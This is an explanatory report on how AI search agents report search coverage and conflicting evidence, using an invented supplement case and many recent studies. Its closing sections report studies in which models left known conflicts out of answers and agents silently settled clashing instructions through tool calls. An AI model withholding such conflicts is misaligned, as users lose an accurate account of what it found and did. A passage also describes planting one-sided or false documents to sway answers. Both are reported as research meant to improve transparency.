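| Unverified source reliance | The agent trusted a source without checking it | 16.5% |
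| Entity-relation misbinding | The agent attached a fact to the wrong person, date or thing | 11.3% |
| Unsupported answer | The agent had no evidence for its answer, and no other category fitted | 3.0% |

Coverage gaps caused 29% to 33% of the failures of agents that searched little, but only 16% to 19% for those that searched a lot. The heavy searchers failed more often through poor handling of candidates and conditions. In a quarter of all failures, the correct answer appeared word for word in the text the agent had retrieved.

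These figures probably understate the coverage problem for questions like the one about the supplement. The benchmark questions have short answers, and a run counts as a failure only if that answer is wrong. An agent that missed half the opposing studies on a disputed treatment might not be counted as failing. Liang and colleagues also discarded runs in which every candidate page was unreachable, because they attributed those failures to the environment rather than the agent.

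It is safer to show users the recorded facts of the search, so they can see what is missing, than to rely on a model to read the log and report any coverage gap. The best AI auditor in the study assigned failures to the right category only 55% of the time, even though it was told that each run had failed.

The sources a search leaves out also depend on the product. *Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared the websites that several systems cited when given 11,000 real search queries. One system was GPT-4o-mini, an older model, with web search. The researchers listed the 100 websites it cited most and the 100 that appeared most often in ordinary Google results. Only about a quarter of the websites on either list were on both. Social media and forums made up 13.4% of the Google results and 0.1% of the model's citations. Encyclopedias and reference works were far more common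 in the model's citations than in the Google results.

Neither selection is necessarily better. Someone asking about the dose of a drug may be glad to avoid forums, but forums may have the best evidence on how people cope with a rare side effect. But the user sees only one selection. Searching also seems to make answers sound more certain. Huang and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini used tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" 40% less often with web search than without it, although it typically cited only three sources.

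The sources a chatbot selects can include commercial ones, as a study of stem-cell treatments shows. Researchers at Simon Fraser University asked six chatbots questions such as "Are stem cells good for autism?", as if from five cities. According to SFU News' *New study warns of dangers behind AI chatbots* (2026), 23.4% of the 5,025 links in the answers led to for-profit businesses selling treatments, while only 3.7% led to government and other public institutions. The for-profit share ranged from 0.8% for Grok to 53% for Meta's Llama, with Claude at 4% and Gemini at 28%.

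About one in six of the for-profit links led to clinics offering a behavioural therapy for autism that the researchers had not asked about. They believe these clinics published pages on stem cells only to appear in related searches. An agent that treats the top results as a fair sample of the evidence can therefore be misled by sellers who know how to get their pages ranked highly.

### What a coverage note should contain

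A coverage note is a short record of the search behind an answer. The table lists what the note contains, and the last column gives the details from the invented supplement case.

| Item | Why it belongs in the note | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Places searched | The user may know of an important collection that is missing | PubMed and the open web |
| Date of the search | New evidence may have appeared since | 5 December 2026 |
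| Search terms | An expert can spot a missing synonym or a one-sided query | The supplement's name with "fall asleep" or "sleep onset" |
| Numbers found, opened and used | A large drop between them shows how much the system passed over | 40 found, 30 opened, 18 used |
| Documents that would not open | They could change the conclusion, and the user may have access to them | Ten journal articles behind paywalls |
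| Languages and publication dates | A filter can hide a whole body of research | English, any year |
| Types of source | A seller's page and a clinical trial deserve different weight | Trials, reviews, news articles and sellers' pages |
| Reason for stopping | A search that ran out of time probably left more to find | The last three queries found nothing new |

The three numbers need fixed definitions, because systems can easily confuse them. "Found" should count relevant documents after the system has removed duplicates. "Opened" should count documents whose full text the system retrieved, not those for which it saw only a search snippet. "Used" should count documents that affected the conclusion, which in the supplement case are the 12 in favour and the 6 against. The number of citations is a poor substitute for any of these, since models sometimes cite pages they have never opened.

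The reason an agent stopped searching is easy to overlook. It may stop because new queries return only familiar documents, because it has used up its budget, or because it has judged its answer complete. Finding only familiar documents is mildly reassuring, although the agent may just have kept rewording the same query. Running out of budget means the search is unfinished. On a disputed question, the agent's own judgment deserves the most suspicion, because an agent can easily judge its answer complete after reading only one side.

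The software around the model should fill in the note from its log, because the model may invent figures if it writes them from memory. Some agents already keep most of the necessary record. *How Harnesses Reshape Agentic Search* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that runs the model, stores the query plan, candidate documents, search history and remaining budget outside it, and supplies the relevant parts at each step. This record was designed to help the agent search better, but it could also provide the search terms, document counts and reason for stopping. The system would still have to record failed attempts to open a page and the type of each source.

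Few readers want all eight items every time. The system can keep the full note one click away and put only the items that affect the conclusion in the answer itself. For the supplement, a short version could read:

> I searched PubMed and the open web in English on 5 December 2026 and found 40 relevant documents. I read 30 of them. The other ten are journal articles behind paywalls, and they could shift the overall evidence in either direction.

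Users learn about the gap from this text even if they never follow the links, which matters because very few do. Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which users clicked on a source in Google's AI summary in only 1% of visits.

### How systematic reviewers report a search

Medical researchers faced the same problem long before AI search. A systematic review is only as good as its search, so journals expect reviewers to report it in detail. The usual standard is PRISMA 2020, a 27-item checklist by Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021). Reviewers who follow it name every source they searched, give the date of each search and provide the full search strategies. Han and colleagues drew on PRISMA 2020 for their scope criteria.

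PRISMA also includes a flow diagram that follows the documents from the first search to the final review. It shows how many records the reviewers found and screened, how many full reports they tried to obtain, and how many they included. One box is for reports they could not retrieve. The ten closed articles in the supplement case would go there, and readers of a systematic review would expect to see them.

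An extension called PRISMA-S, by Rethlefsen, Kirtley and colleagues (2021), adds 16 items on the search alone. Reviewers should copy their search strategies exactly as they ran them, because a paraphrase can hide a mistake. They should also describe and justify any limits on language or date, or state that they set none. It is useful for AI systems to state this too, because if a note doesn't mention languages, the user cannot tell whether the system searched in every language or only in English.

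A coverage note needs to give the reason for stopping the search, which neither checklist lists as an item. Reviewers usually plan the search in advance and screen everything it returns, so they don't decide along the way when to stop. An agent writes each query after reading the results of the last one and decides for itself when to finish.

A coverage note lets users inspect an agent's search, but it does not make the search repeatable. If a user asks the same question again, the agent may write different queries and read different documents. By contrast, another team can run a systematic review's search strategy in the same database and expect similar results. Even with a coverage note, a search of a few minutes is not a systematic review, in which two people often screen the records independently.

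### No evidence found and evidence of no effect

An AI system can truthfully report that it found no evidence whenever its search fails, for whatever reason, so an empty result may reveal very little about the subject. Users can easily read "I found no evidence that the supplement works" as "the supplement does not work", but that conclusion requires studies that looked for an effect and were capable of finding one.

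Trial size also affects how large a benefit a finding of no difference can rule out. If another trial as small as the invented 20-person one found no average difference, its 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 14 minutes slower to 14 minutes faster, which includes benefits most users would welcome. With 2,000 people, the interval would be about 1.3 minutes either way. In a well-designed trial, that would be good evidence that the supplement has no effect worth paying for.

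An average score can hide the same distinction. In the MS2 data that Xiao and colleagues use, a study gets a score near 0 either if it probably found no significant difference or if the data give equal probabilities to an increase and a decrease. A pool average of 0 is even more ambiguous, because it could come from 20 studies that found no difference or from ten that found an increase and ten that found a decrease. A system should therefore keep separate counts of studies that found no clear difference, studies that found opposite effects and documents that did not address the question. In the supplement case, the 12 documents that neither support nor contradict the claim do not show that the supplement fails.

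The more likely a search is to find existing evidence, the more strongly an empty result suggests that there is none. A search that usually finds 90% of the relevant studies has a 10% chance of missing the only study on a question, while one that usually finds 40% has a 60% chance. Developers can estimate the share a system finds by checking how many of the studies listed in published reviews it finds without help. This share will vary by subject, so a good result for medicine does not mean the system will do as well on local planning rules.

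Until a system has figures like these, it should say where it searched when it finds nothing. Its log can support "I found no trials in PubMed" but not "There are no trials," which also covers other databases, other languages and unpublished files.

### Why the number of sources misleads

Many AI products display the number of sources next to the answer, and a larger number makes the answer look more thorough. But users can't judge coverage from that number unless they also know how many documents the system found. Twelve sources could be all the relevant documents that exist, or only the favourable ones from a much larger set. In the supplement case, "based on 12 studies" could describe an answer that left out all six documents against the claim.

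A count of sources also doesn't show who wrote them. In the stem-cell study, the chatbots gave about nine links per query on average, but almost a quarter of the links led to businesses that sold treatments. Most users would learn more from a list of three trials than from nine links to such businesses.

Some of the sources listed with an answer may have barely influenced it. Huang and colleagues split a sample of answers into individual facts and estimated how many of those facts each cited source supported. In Google's AI Overviews, the average share of facts supported by a social media or forum page was 22 percentage points below the average for all cited sources. These pages made up 8.5% of the citations, so the source lists made the answers seem to draw on a wider variety of sources than they did. AI Overviews also cited more sources per answer than GPT-4o-mini did, but the typical source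 supported fewer of the facts.

Huang and colleagues also found that short pages supported fewer facts than long ones. Part of that gap comes from their method, which scores each source by its best-matching passage and so favours pages with more passages. Their measure also doesn't show whether a neglected source deserved more attention, since a forum page, for example, may have added nothing new.

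A more useful count would show the number of independent studies on each side, by type, and the number of documents the system found but did not read. For the supplement, the system can already report 12 documents in favour, 6 against and 10 unread. It would still have to check how many separate studies the 18 documents that take a side are based on.

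## Sorting and reporting disagreement between sources

In the invented supplement case, the system has 12 documents that support the claim and 6 that contradict it. What the system should tell the user depends on why the documents disagree. If the six are out of date, the user may need only the newer finding. If they report trials that are as good as those in the other 12, the user needs to hear both results.

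### Five kinds of disagreement

In *DRAGged into CONFLICTS*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) divide search results into five categories and recommend a different response to each. These examples come from CONFLICTS, a Google Research benchmark based on those categories.

| Category | Example | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | "When did the Titanic set sail?" One source gives 10 April 1912 and another just April 1912 | Answer directly, without hedging |
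| Complementary information | "Is public transportation faster than driving in cities?" It depends on the city | Combine the answers, but not as a debate |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | "Is fasting beneficial for individuals with diabetes?" Some sources favour it and others advise against it | Explain that sources disagree and summarise each side neutrally |
| Outdated information | "How many countries have recognized same-sex marriage?" Sources give 35, 37 and 38 | Give the latest figure, with the older ones optional |
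| Misinformation | "When did season 5 of Prison Break come out?" One source gives the date of the last episode | Ignore the wrong source and give the correct date |

An AI system should present differences between sources as a debate only when their opinions or findings conflict. When asked how many people had been on the International Space Station, one model gave 258 as of May 2022 but added that "other sources" put the number above 260. A reader would think the sources disagreed, but the number had grown between counts. A better answer gave 279 as of March 2024 and described the other figures as older.

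Trying to reconcile every source can turn a mistake into a fact. One answer about Prison Break reconciled two dates by stating that the season premiered on 4 April 2017 and "was released" on 30 May. But if a system reports every discrepancy as a dispute, users learn to ignore the warnings, much as they do with a blanket disclaimer.

The hardest distinction is between complementary and conflicting sources. Cattan and colleagues treat sources as complementary if one person could reasonably agree with all of them. A person can accept that buses are faster in one city and cars in another, but not that a treatment both works and doesn't work for the same patients.

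### How well models respond to each kind

CONFLICTS contains 458 questions from four existing datasets, each with about nine Google results. Two annotators with linguistic expertise labelled each question independently and discussed their disagreements, and a third expert reviewed the label. They found no conflict in 161 questions, complementary information in 115, conflicting opinions or findings in 115, outdated information in 62 and misinformation in 5. The researchers chose questions that were likely to produce conflicts, so these counts do not show how often conflicts occur in ordinary searches.

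Cattan and colleagues then had models answer the questions under several conditions. In one, the model received the question and the search results as usual. In another, it first classified the conflict, then answered with that category in its instructions. In a third, the researchers gave it the correct category. A second model judged whether each answer followed the recommended response, and agreed with human judges on 89% of a sample of 100.

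The table gives the share of appropriate responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode, the best model tested.

| Category | Ordinary prompt | Classifies first | Told the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 78.4% | 74.7% | 90.1% |
| Complementary information | 83.3% | 83.3% | 94.7% |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2% | 75.8% | 80.3% |
| Conflicting opinions or findings | 36.2% | 73.3% | 87.9% |

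With an ordinary prompt, the model handled only about a third of the real disputes well. In a sample of its failures, the answers to these questions gave only one view or strongly favoured one. Having the model classify the conflict before answering doubled the share of appropriate responses. But it also lowered the score on questions without a conflict, probably because the model sometimes found a dispute where there was none.

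On the benchmark, the step is worthwhile. The model gave about 43 more appropriate answers on disputed questions and about 6 fewer on questions without conflict, a loss small enough to be partly chance. The balance could be different in a live product. The gain of 37.1 points is ten times the loss of 3.7, so if these rates held, the step would spoil more answers than it improved in a product that received more than ten straightforward questions for every disputed one. A developer should therefore measure the mix of questions before applying the step to all of them. Spoiled answers may matter less, though, since needless hedging on a simple fact usually does less harm than hiding a dispute about a treatment.

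Much of the remaining error comes from choosing the wrong category. Across the six model configurations, the share of appropriate responses rose by an average of 9 points when the model classified the disagreement first, and by 24 points when it was told the right category. Newer models have narrowed this gap only slightly. In *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) repeated the classification test in October 2026 on 406 of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, choosing the right category for 70.0% of them, compared with 61.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Letting it think for longer reduced its score to 66.7%.

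No system in that test recognised misinformation reliably, although four cases are too few to show how often they would miss it. Khatri and colleagues therefore also planted a false source among sources that agreed with one another. The probability that the smaller models gave to misinformation often indicated the false source more clearly than the category they chose. A system could recheck its sources when that probability is raised, even if its first choice is "no conflict".

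### Detecting conflict among retrieved documents

A system has to find a disagreement before it can classify it. The checks described earlier compare a claim with the passage it cites, but to find conflicting evidence, the system has to compare the claim with every document it has opened, including those it does not plan to cite. An answer with four claims and 30 documents requires 120 comparisons.

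Another approach is to compare the documents with each other before the system writes anything. *ConflictRAG* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) does this in a pipeline that detects a conflict, classifies it as factual, temporal or a matter of opinion, and then resolves it. Comparing every pair takes ten comparisons for five documents, but 435 for 30. To save money, a small classifier decides the 73% of pairs it is confident about, and the rest go to a language model. This cut costs by 62% compared with sending every pair to the language model, but accuracy fell from 95.1% to 90.8%.

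Opinion conflicts were the hardest for *ConflictRAG* to identify, because the line between fact and opinion is often unclear. But the category was important: when the researchers removed the classification step and treated every conflict as factual, the share of correct answers fell from 71.4% to 63.5%. The system could still detect the conflicts, but it tried to choose one answer in cases where it should have reported several views.

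Similarity in topic can't reveal whether two texts conflict. In *Seeing through the Conflict*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore train two separate encoders, models that turn text into lists of numbers. One measures whether two texts concern the same subject, and the other measures whether they agree on the facts. A high score on the first and a low score on the second indicate a conflict. On a test set built from Wikidata facts, this method scored 84.3 out of 100 for conflict detection, compared with 71.2 for simply prompting a model. Conflicts between real documents are harder to detect because few are as plain as a fact and its negation.

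Ye and colleagues mainly study a different conflict, between the retrieved documents and what the model learned in training. To detect it, *ConflictRAG* has the model answer once with the documents and once without them, then uses a second prompt to compare the two answers. This check was right 81% of the time in a sample of 100 questions. When the answers differ, *ConflictRAG* uses the one based on the documents, which is sensible for recent events but risky if the search has returned only poor pages.

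Classification can be inexpensive. Khatri and colleagues tested 11 decision models, which return a probability for each of a fixed set of options instead of writing text. The best one chose the right category for 67.0% of the questions. None cost more than $0.41 per thousand questions, compared with $3.65 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers also paired each decision model with Gemini, sending Gemini only the quarter of questions on which the decision model was least confident. Eight of the 11 pairs were statistically tied with Gemini alone, at 25% to 37% of its cost.

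Every decision model performed worse when a series of simpler yes-or-no questions replaced the choice between five categories. One model usually answered yes when asked whether all the sources could be correct, even on contested topics, so it labelled 89 of the 102 real disputes as complementary information. An assistant that relied on those labels would combine opposing findings into one answer without showing that they conflict.

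### Two scores for unacknowledged conflict

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, offer a way to measure whether a finished answer ignores conflicting evidence. Their method splits the answer into claims and labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each one. It then calculates two scores, and lower is better for both:

- Count score = claims with both supporting and contradicting documents ÷ all claims
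- Ratio score = the average, over all claims, of contradicting documents ÷ (supporting + contradicting documents)

Suppose the supplement answer makes these four claims:

| Invented claim | Documents for | Documents against | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplement helps people fall asleep faster | 12 | 6 | 6 ÷ 18 = 0.33 |
| It helps them stay asleep | 3 | 1 | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Most of the trials lasted less than a month | 5 | 0 | 0 |
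| The supplement comes as a tablet | 8 | 0 | 0 |

Two of the four claims have documents on both sides, so the count score is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. The ratio score is (0.33 + 0.25 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4, or about 0.15.

The count score treats a claim with one dissenting document out of 18 the same as a claim with nine on each side, and the ratio score corrects for this. Both scores are easy to lower without making the answer more honest. If the answer added four more uncontested facts about the tablet, both scores would halve, the count score to 0.25 and the ratio score to about 0.07, but the user would know no more about the dispute. The count score also misses a claim that every source contradicts, because no source supports it. That claim's ratio would be 1, the worst possible.

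An answer can score better by acknowledging the conflict, because a document counts as supporting a claim if it supports any part of the claim. If the first claim became "Most studies find that the supplement helps people fall asleep faster, but some find no benefit," all 18 documents would support at least part of it. The count score would fall to 0.25 and the ratio score to about 0.06.

The labels behind the scores seem fairly reliable. In a test with 2,293 examples, Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly classified 93% of claims as having or not having conflicting evidence. Of the 50 errors the researchers inspected, they traced 28 to mistakes in the test data. But many of the conflicts were artificial, such as a false answer inserted into a real passage.

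### Why asking for balance barely helped

Liu and colleagues also used the scores to test whether prompts could make newer models acknowledge conflicts. They gave GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3-32B sets of conflicting web pages and asked for a three-paragraph report, using three different prompts. The plain prompt did not mention conflict. The second included an instruction to hedge and consider all perspectives, and the third gave detailed rules, such as attributing information to its source and explicitly noting conflicts.

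| Count score | Plain prompt | Request for balance | Detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.513 | 0.504 | 0.502 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.527 | 0.510 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.539 | 0.520 | 0.558 |

The scores hardly moved, and Qwen3 did worst with the most detailed instructions. This seems inconsistent with CONFLICTS, where classifying first doubled the share of appropriate responses to disputed questions. The different measures could explain much of the gap. In CONFLICTS, a judge read the whole answer and decided whether it reflected the dispute. ConflictScore breaks the answer into claims, so it can penalise an answer that reports each side in a separate sentence.

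The supplement answer shows how this could happen. Suppose it replaced its first claim with two sentences: "Twelve documents report that the supplement helps people fall asleep faster. Six report that it does not." If the scoring model drops the attributions, it is left with two opposite claims. The first has 12 documents for and 6 against, and the second has the reverse. With the other three claims, the count score rises from 0.5 to 3 ÷ 5 = 0.6 and the ratio score from 0.15 to 0.25. Both scores get worse even though the answer now describes the dispute more clearly. Liu and colleagues suspect that something like this explains why the detailed rules, which required the model to attribute each finding, did not help.

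The tasks also differed. Both studies used questions from a dataset of contested topics, but Liu and colleagues replaced each question with a request for a report on its subject. A model can write a report on infinite scrolling by describing its history and uses, without addressing the dispute it would have to deal with if asked "Is infinite scrolling a good web design technique?"

The instructions may matter too. A model asked to be balanced must work out where balance is needed, whereas the CONFLICTS method makes it identify the type of conflict first. Gemini 2.5 Flash still handled 69.8% of the disputed questions well when it classified the conflict and answered in a single response instead of two steps. The studies used different models, so it is also possible that the newer ones respond less to such prompts, but nobody has tested the same models with both measures.

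Telling a model which claims have conflicting evidence seems more promising for developers than asking it for balance in general. Liu and colleagues tried this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model answered from ten search results, received the conflicts that ConflictScore had found, and answered again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.0%, compared with 86.8% when the prompt only asked for careful use of the evidence. The other three models gained between 1.0 and 2.4 points over their ordinary answers.

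On questions where ConflictScore found a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. The approach can fail when more sources support a wrong answer. One of the models correctly answered that Singapore bans the import and sale of chewing gum but not chewing it. After seeing that several documents disagreed, it switched to the answer with more support.

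### The cues models follow

In *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026) examined which cues models use to choose between conflicting sources. Each of their invented cases described a risk that changed over time, such as the risk that a machine would fail. The model had to predict whether the risk would be high or low from two conflicting pieces of evidence, only one of which was right. These were usually a written summary and a series of measurements.

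When one source was more recent, and therefore correct, most of the models chose it fairly consistently. They were worse at using signs of unreliability, such as a note that a summary came from partly corrupted data, or a series with half its values missing. They also relied too much on forecasts from an external tool, which were always wrong in this test. Several models followed the tool almost every time when its forecast came after the correct evidence.

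The order of the evidence mattered in all these tests, and evidence placed later in the prompt usually had more influence. A retrieval system that lists its best source first could therefore reduce that source's influence. The reversed-order test described earlier can also detect this.

The test used seven small open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. The prompt also made the dates unusually prominent by including a time for each source and a warning that one might be more recent. By contrast, Khatri and colleagues found that publication dates had no measurable effect on how the decision models classified conflicts among ordinary search results. Developers who want a model to use dates should probably state them clearly and explain why they matter.

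In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested whether models trust reliable publishers more than unreliable ones. They asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, then told them that a news site had given a different figure and asked again. The sites had ratings for reliability and popularity. A discerning model should change its answer more for a reliable site, but the correlation between reliability and the size of the change was only 0.03, where 0 means no relationship. The correlation with popularity was also tiny, at 0.07.

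Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures but no better at favouring reliable sites. When asked to rate the sites' reliability, the models gave ratings that correlated at 0.41 with the published ones. Rating a site before answering made models rely more on the sites they rated highly. Ashkinaze and colleagues recommend instructing models to do this as an easy improvement, although the correlation between the models' reliance on sites and the published ratings still reached only 0.09. The newest models tested were GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini. All the sources were news sites, and it may be easier to tell a medical journal from a shop.

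The number of sources supporting an answer also strongly influences models. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), some questions had two correct answers, such as Michael Jordan's birth year, which is 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor. One answer always had a single supporting document. As the researchers increased the number of documents supporting the other answer from one to three, a model that read all the documents together became more likely to leave out the first answer, and its performance fell by up to 8%.

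The paper's remedy is to give each document to a separate agent and then let the agents debate, so that a lone document is still considered. This reduced the effect of one answer having more supporting documents, but it did not solve the problem of deciding which source is wrong. On a harder set that mixed ambiguous questions with false documents, the best system answered only 34.4% of the questions completely correctly, compared with 32.6% for the same model reading all the documents at once.

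### Weighing sources instead of counting them

Models seem to give too much weight to the number of sources and too little to their reliability, so the system should work out how much each source contributes before the model writes. It can begin by checking which sources are independent. Suppose the 12 supporting documents in the invented case are five trial reports, four news articles about those trials and three sellers' pages that cite them. The six opposing documents are four trial reports, a review of those trials and a news article about one of them. If the system counts trials instead of documents, the 12–6 lead shrinks to 5–4.

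Shared authors, shared trial registration numbers and identical results can show that two documents describe the same study. A news article can be harder to trace because it may mention only "a new study". If the system can't identify the study behind a document, it should not count the document as separate evidence.

*ConflictRAG* ranks conflicting sources by quality. A language model scores each source for authority, recency, relevance, specificity and consistency with the other sources, and the method gives more weight to the criteria on which the sources differ most. On 200 factual conflicts, it chose the source that humans preferred 82.7% of the time, compared with 78.3% when a model simply picked a source and 71.2% when all five criteria had equal weight.

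That gain is modest, and the weights need to be chosen carefully. A criterion on which sources differ widely helps tell them apart, but it may not show which of them is right. Rewarding consistency can also favour a mistaken majority, as the researchers acknowledge. Dropping the consistency criterion reduced accuracy by only 2.1 points, so a developer worried about copied articles could leave it out. For medical questions, the size and design of the study should count for more than the prestige of the website that reports it.

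How much a source's date matters depends on the question. *ConflictRAG* gives the example of a search that returns a 2010 guideline recommending 400 units of vitamin D a day and a 2020 guideline recommending 600 to 800. If the same body issued both, the newer one normally replaces the older. If they come from different countries or apply to different age groups, both may still be valid. A medical assistant that searches dozens of guidelines, like the one in Zanzibar, could retrieve such a pair in one search.

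A rule that always prefers the latest source would be right for the number of visitors to the space station, because a new count replaces the old one. It would be wrong for the effect of a supplement, because a new trial does not replace an older one. Both trials are evidence about the same effect, and the older one may be better.

### False balance

A system that has learned to report disagreement can overstate it. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026) defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence or an expert consensus clearly favours one. It often results from the journalistic aim of showing both sides, which interest groups can exploit to spread doubt about established findings.

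An AI system could easily do the same if it used a fixed quota of sources for each side. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) added true but one-sided documents to a collection about 210 controversial questions. When these made up about 19% of the documents on a topic, the answers of all four models shifted towards the favoured side. The paper's defence uses such a quota, giving the model two supporting documents, two opposing ones and one neutral one, with an instruction to avoid bias. This moved the answers back towards the middle.

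Yang and colleagues intend this only for controversial questions with no generally accepted answer, where it makes sense. In the invented supplement case, it would turn a 12-to-6 split among the documents into a 2-to-2 split. The distortion would be much worse on a settled question. If 95 of 100 documents supported a finding and 5 disputed it, the disputing documents would rise from 5% of the collection to 40% of what the model read.

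Common measures of balance can also encourage this mistake. The audit by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues requires a statement on each side, which suits open debates but would penalise a correct answer on a settled question. ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so an answer can improve its score by including a conspiracy website's view. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting or filtering sources by reliability. In a small trial, asking a model to first judge the documents' trustworthiness raised its accuracy on TruthfulQA only from 85.0% to 85.2%.

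An instruction to "summarise both sides neutrally" calls for a fair description of each finding, but it does not require equal space or equal confidence. If nine good trials find a benefit and one poor trial does not, an accurate summary has to lean towards the benefit. A judging model that marks down any answer with a preference would mark down the accurate summary in this case.

Some evidence suggests that models do not fall into false balance merely because a user is sceptical. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) tested three models with users who expressed doubts about science. None of them shifted towards presenting both sides as equal, and Llama instead used about three times as much language asserting a scientific consensus. The greater risk may therefore come from developers' instructions to look for disagreement, which would fit the lower scores in CONFLICTS on questions without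 conflict.

A system can weigh the evidence and then report how it is distributed. Users will draw very different conclusions from "nearly all the large trials found a benefit" and "the trials are evenly split", though both statements acknowledge disagreement. A strong dissenting source is worth mentioning even if it stands alone, particularly if it reports a serious harm. The system can usually leave out a weak one unless the user is likely to see it elsewhere, in which case the answer can explain why it is unconvincing.

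### Saying why the sources differ

A user who learns only that sources disagree still has to decide which to believe. The reason for the disagreement is often more useful, because it can show which result applies to them. Four kinds of difference are worth checking first:

| Difference | Example | What the answer can add |
|---|---|---|
| Population | A drug helps adults but not children | Which group each study included |
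| Dose | A tablet works at 5 mg but not at 1 mg | The dose in each study |
| Definition | The largest airport is King Fahd by area, while Atlanta is the busiest | What each source measures |
| Date | A guideline has changed since 2010 | When each source appeared and whether it still applies |

The airport example comes from CONFLICTS, and the drug and tablet examples are invented. Differences in definition are easy to mistake for errors. *ConflictScore* includes a similar case, in which the biggest university in the United States depends on whether the count includes online students. The disagreement disappears once the answer states the definitions.

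Explaining why sources disagree usually requires their full text. Cattan and colleagues found that Google's snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, which look contradictory. The full articles showed that the dates referred to different events, such as the founding of a division and the release of a car. A system that reads only snippets would either report a false dispute or pick one date at random.

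For research findings, the system can add the population, dose and date to each study's record, then compare the favourable studies with the unfavourable ones. Suppose four of the five favourable supplement trials included people with insomnia, while all four unfavourable ones included people who already slept well. Much of the conflict could then be complementary information, because the supplement may help people with insomnia and do nothing for others.

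This explanation is still a guess, because the trials may also differ in dose, quality or length. With only nine trials, a system that compares enough features will probably find one that separates the two sides by chance. A trial that included both groups and compared their results would be much better evidence. Until one exists, the answer should present the explanation as a possibility, along with the trial that does not fit:

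> Five of the trials I read found that people fell asleep faster with the supplement, and four found no benefit. Four of the five favourable trials studied people with insomnia, while the four that found no benefit studied people who sleep well. That may explain the difference, but no trial has compared the two groups directly. I could not open ten other articles, and their results could change this assessment.

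If the system finds no plausible reason for the disagreement, it should say so. An invented explanation would be worse than none, because it would give the user an unfounded reason to dismiss one set of results. The system can still describe how the studies differ in size and design, which helps the user judge how much weight each side deserves.

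## Why models leave out limits they can recognise

A system can retrieve sources that disagree, identify the disagreement when asked, and still leave it out of its answer. Better detection would not fix this omission, so developers need to know whether a caveat is missing because the model did not detect the problem or because it did not report it.

### Raising a conflict only when asked

Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, gave five language models prompts that each assigned two opposing roles, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse, and gave neither priority. The model then received either an ordinary request, such as whether to bet a day's income on the horses, or a direct question about whether the two roles were compatible.

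| How the response treated the conflict | Direct question | Ordinary request |
|---|---|---|
| Stated that the roles were incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| Mentioned only a tension | 63% | 43% |
| Mentioned neither | 4% | 50% |

When asked directly, the models mentioned the conflict in 96% of their replies, but they left it out of half their ordinary answers. Of the answers to the conflicting prompts, 45% followed one role and ignored the other. Another 30% looked like compromises, but about a third of these still favoured one role. When the roles were buyer and seller, 62% of the compromises favoured the buyer.

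The 96% probably overstates how well the models recognise conflicts. Asking whether two roles are compatible hints that they may not be, and all eight pairs in the study were opposed, so a model that called every pair incompatible would have scored just as well. The gap between the two columns also varied among the five models, which were all small or mid-sized. It was largest for Llama 3.1 8B, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite raised the conflict unprompted most often. Still, the gap is too large for poor recognition to be a likely explanation for every conflict the models didn't raise.

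### Tool calls with no place for a caveat

Agents often act by sending a tool call, a structured command to another program. Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, tested what three open-weight models do when a user's stored preferences contradict a developer's written procedure. In one of the 52 scenarios, according to the stored memory, the user always deployed software to an old server, but the procedure required a new one. The task was simply "Initiate the deployment process."

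In 89.0% of the 1,383 completed runs, the agent did not tell the user about the contradiction. It stopped to ask in 5.9% and mentioned the contradiction without stopping in 5.1%. The agents settled the contradiction with a tool call in 887 runs, and 876 of those calls came with no text. The deployment tool accepted only the server's address as input, so the agent could not explain its choice in the command.

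Pandey's description of disclosure as "structurally unavailable" in such cases is slightly too strong, because 11 of the tool calls came with text. Each run also covered only one task in isolation. In many products, the agent writes to the user after the tool finishes, which would give it another chance to mention the conflict.

The format can't explain every failure to disclose the conflict either. In about 71% of the runs without a disclosure, the agent made tool calls and wrote no text. In another 354 runs, or 70% of all runs with text, it wrote something but left the conflict out. The true figure may be a little lower, because Pandey searched for certain wording to identify disclosures and could have missed some paraphrases.

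### From conflicting instructions to conflicting evidence

Both studies concern instructions and preferences, so their percentages do not apply to conflicting evidence. Models might disclose conflicting evidence more readily than conflicting instructions. An agent told to deploy to two different servers can't do both in one action, and the person who wrote the instructions may already know that they clash. But an answer about a supplement can easily include two conflicting findings, and the user needs to know about the disagreement to judge the answer.

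Pandey's factual conflicts usually set an old record against a newer document. In these conflicts and in those over procedure, every model followed the developer's document more often when that document was nearer to the task in the prompt. In the factual conflicts, the rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 52% to 69%. Carletti and colleagues found similar order effects with conflicting evidence. If the answer doesn't mention the conflict, the user has no reason to suspect that the order of the documents affected the answer.

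In the CONFLICTS test described earlier, where models answer from search results, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave appropriate responses to disputed questions twice as often when it was made to classify the disagreement first. The model could evidently recognise many of the disputes that its ordinary answers left out.

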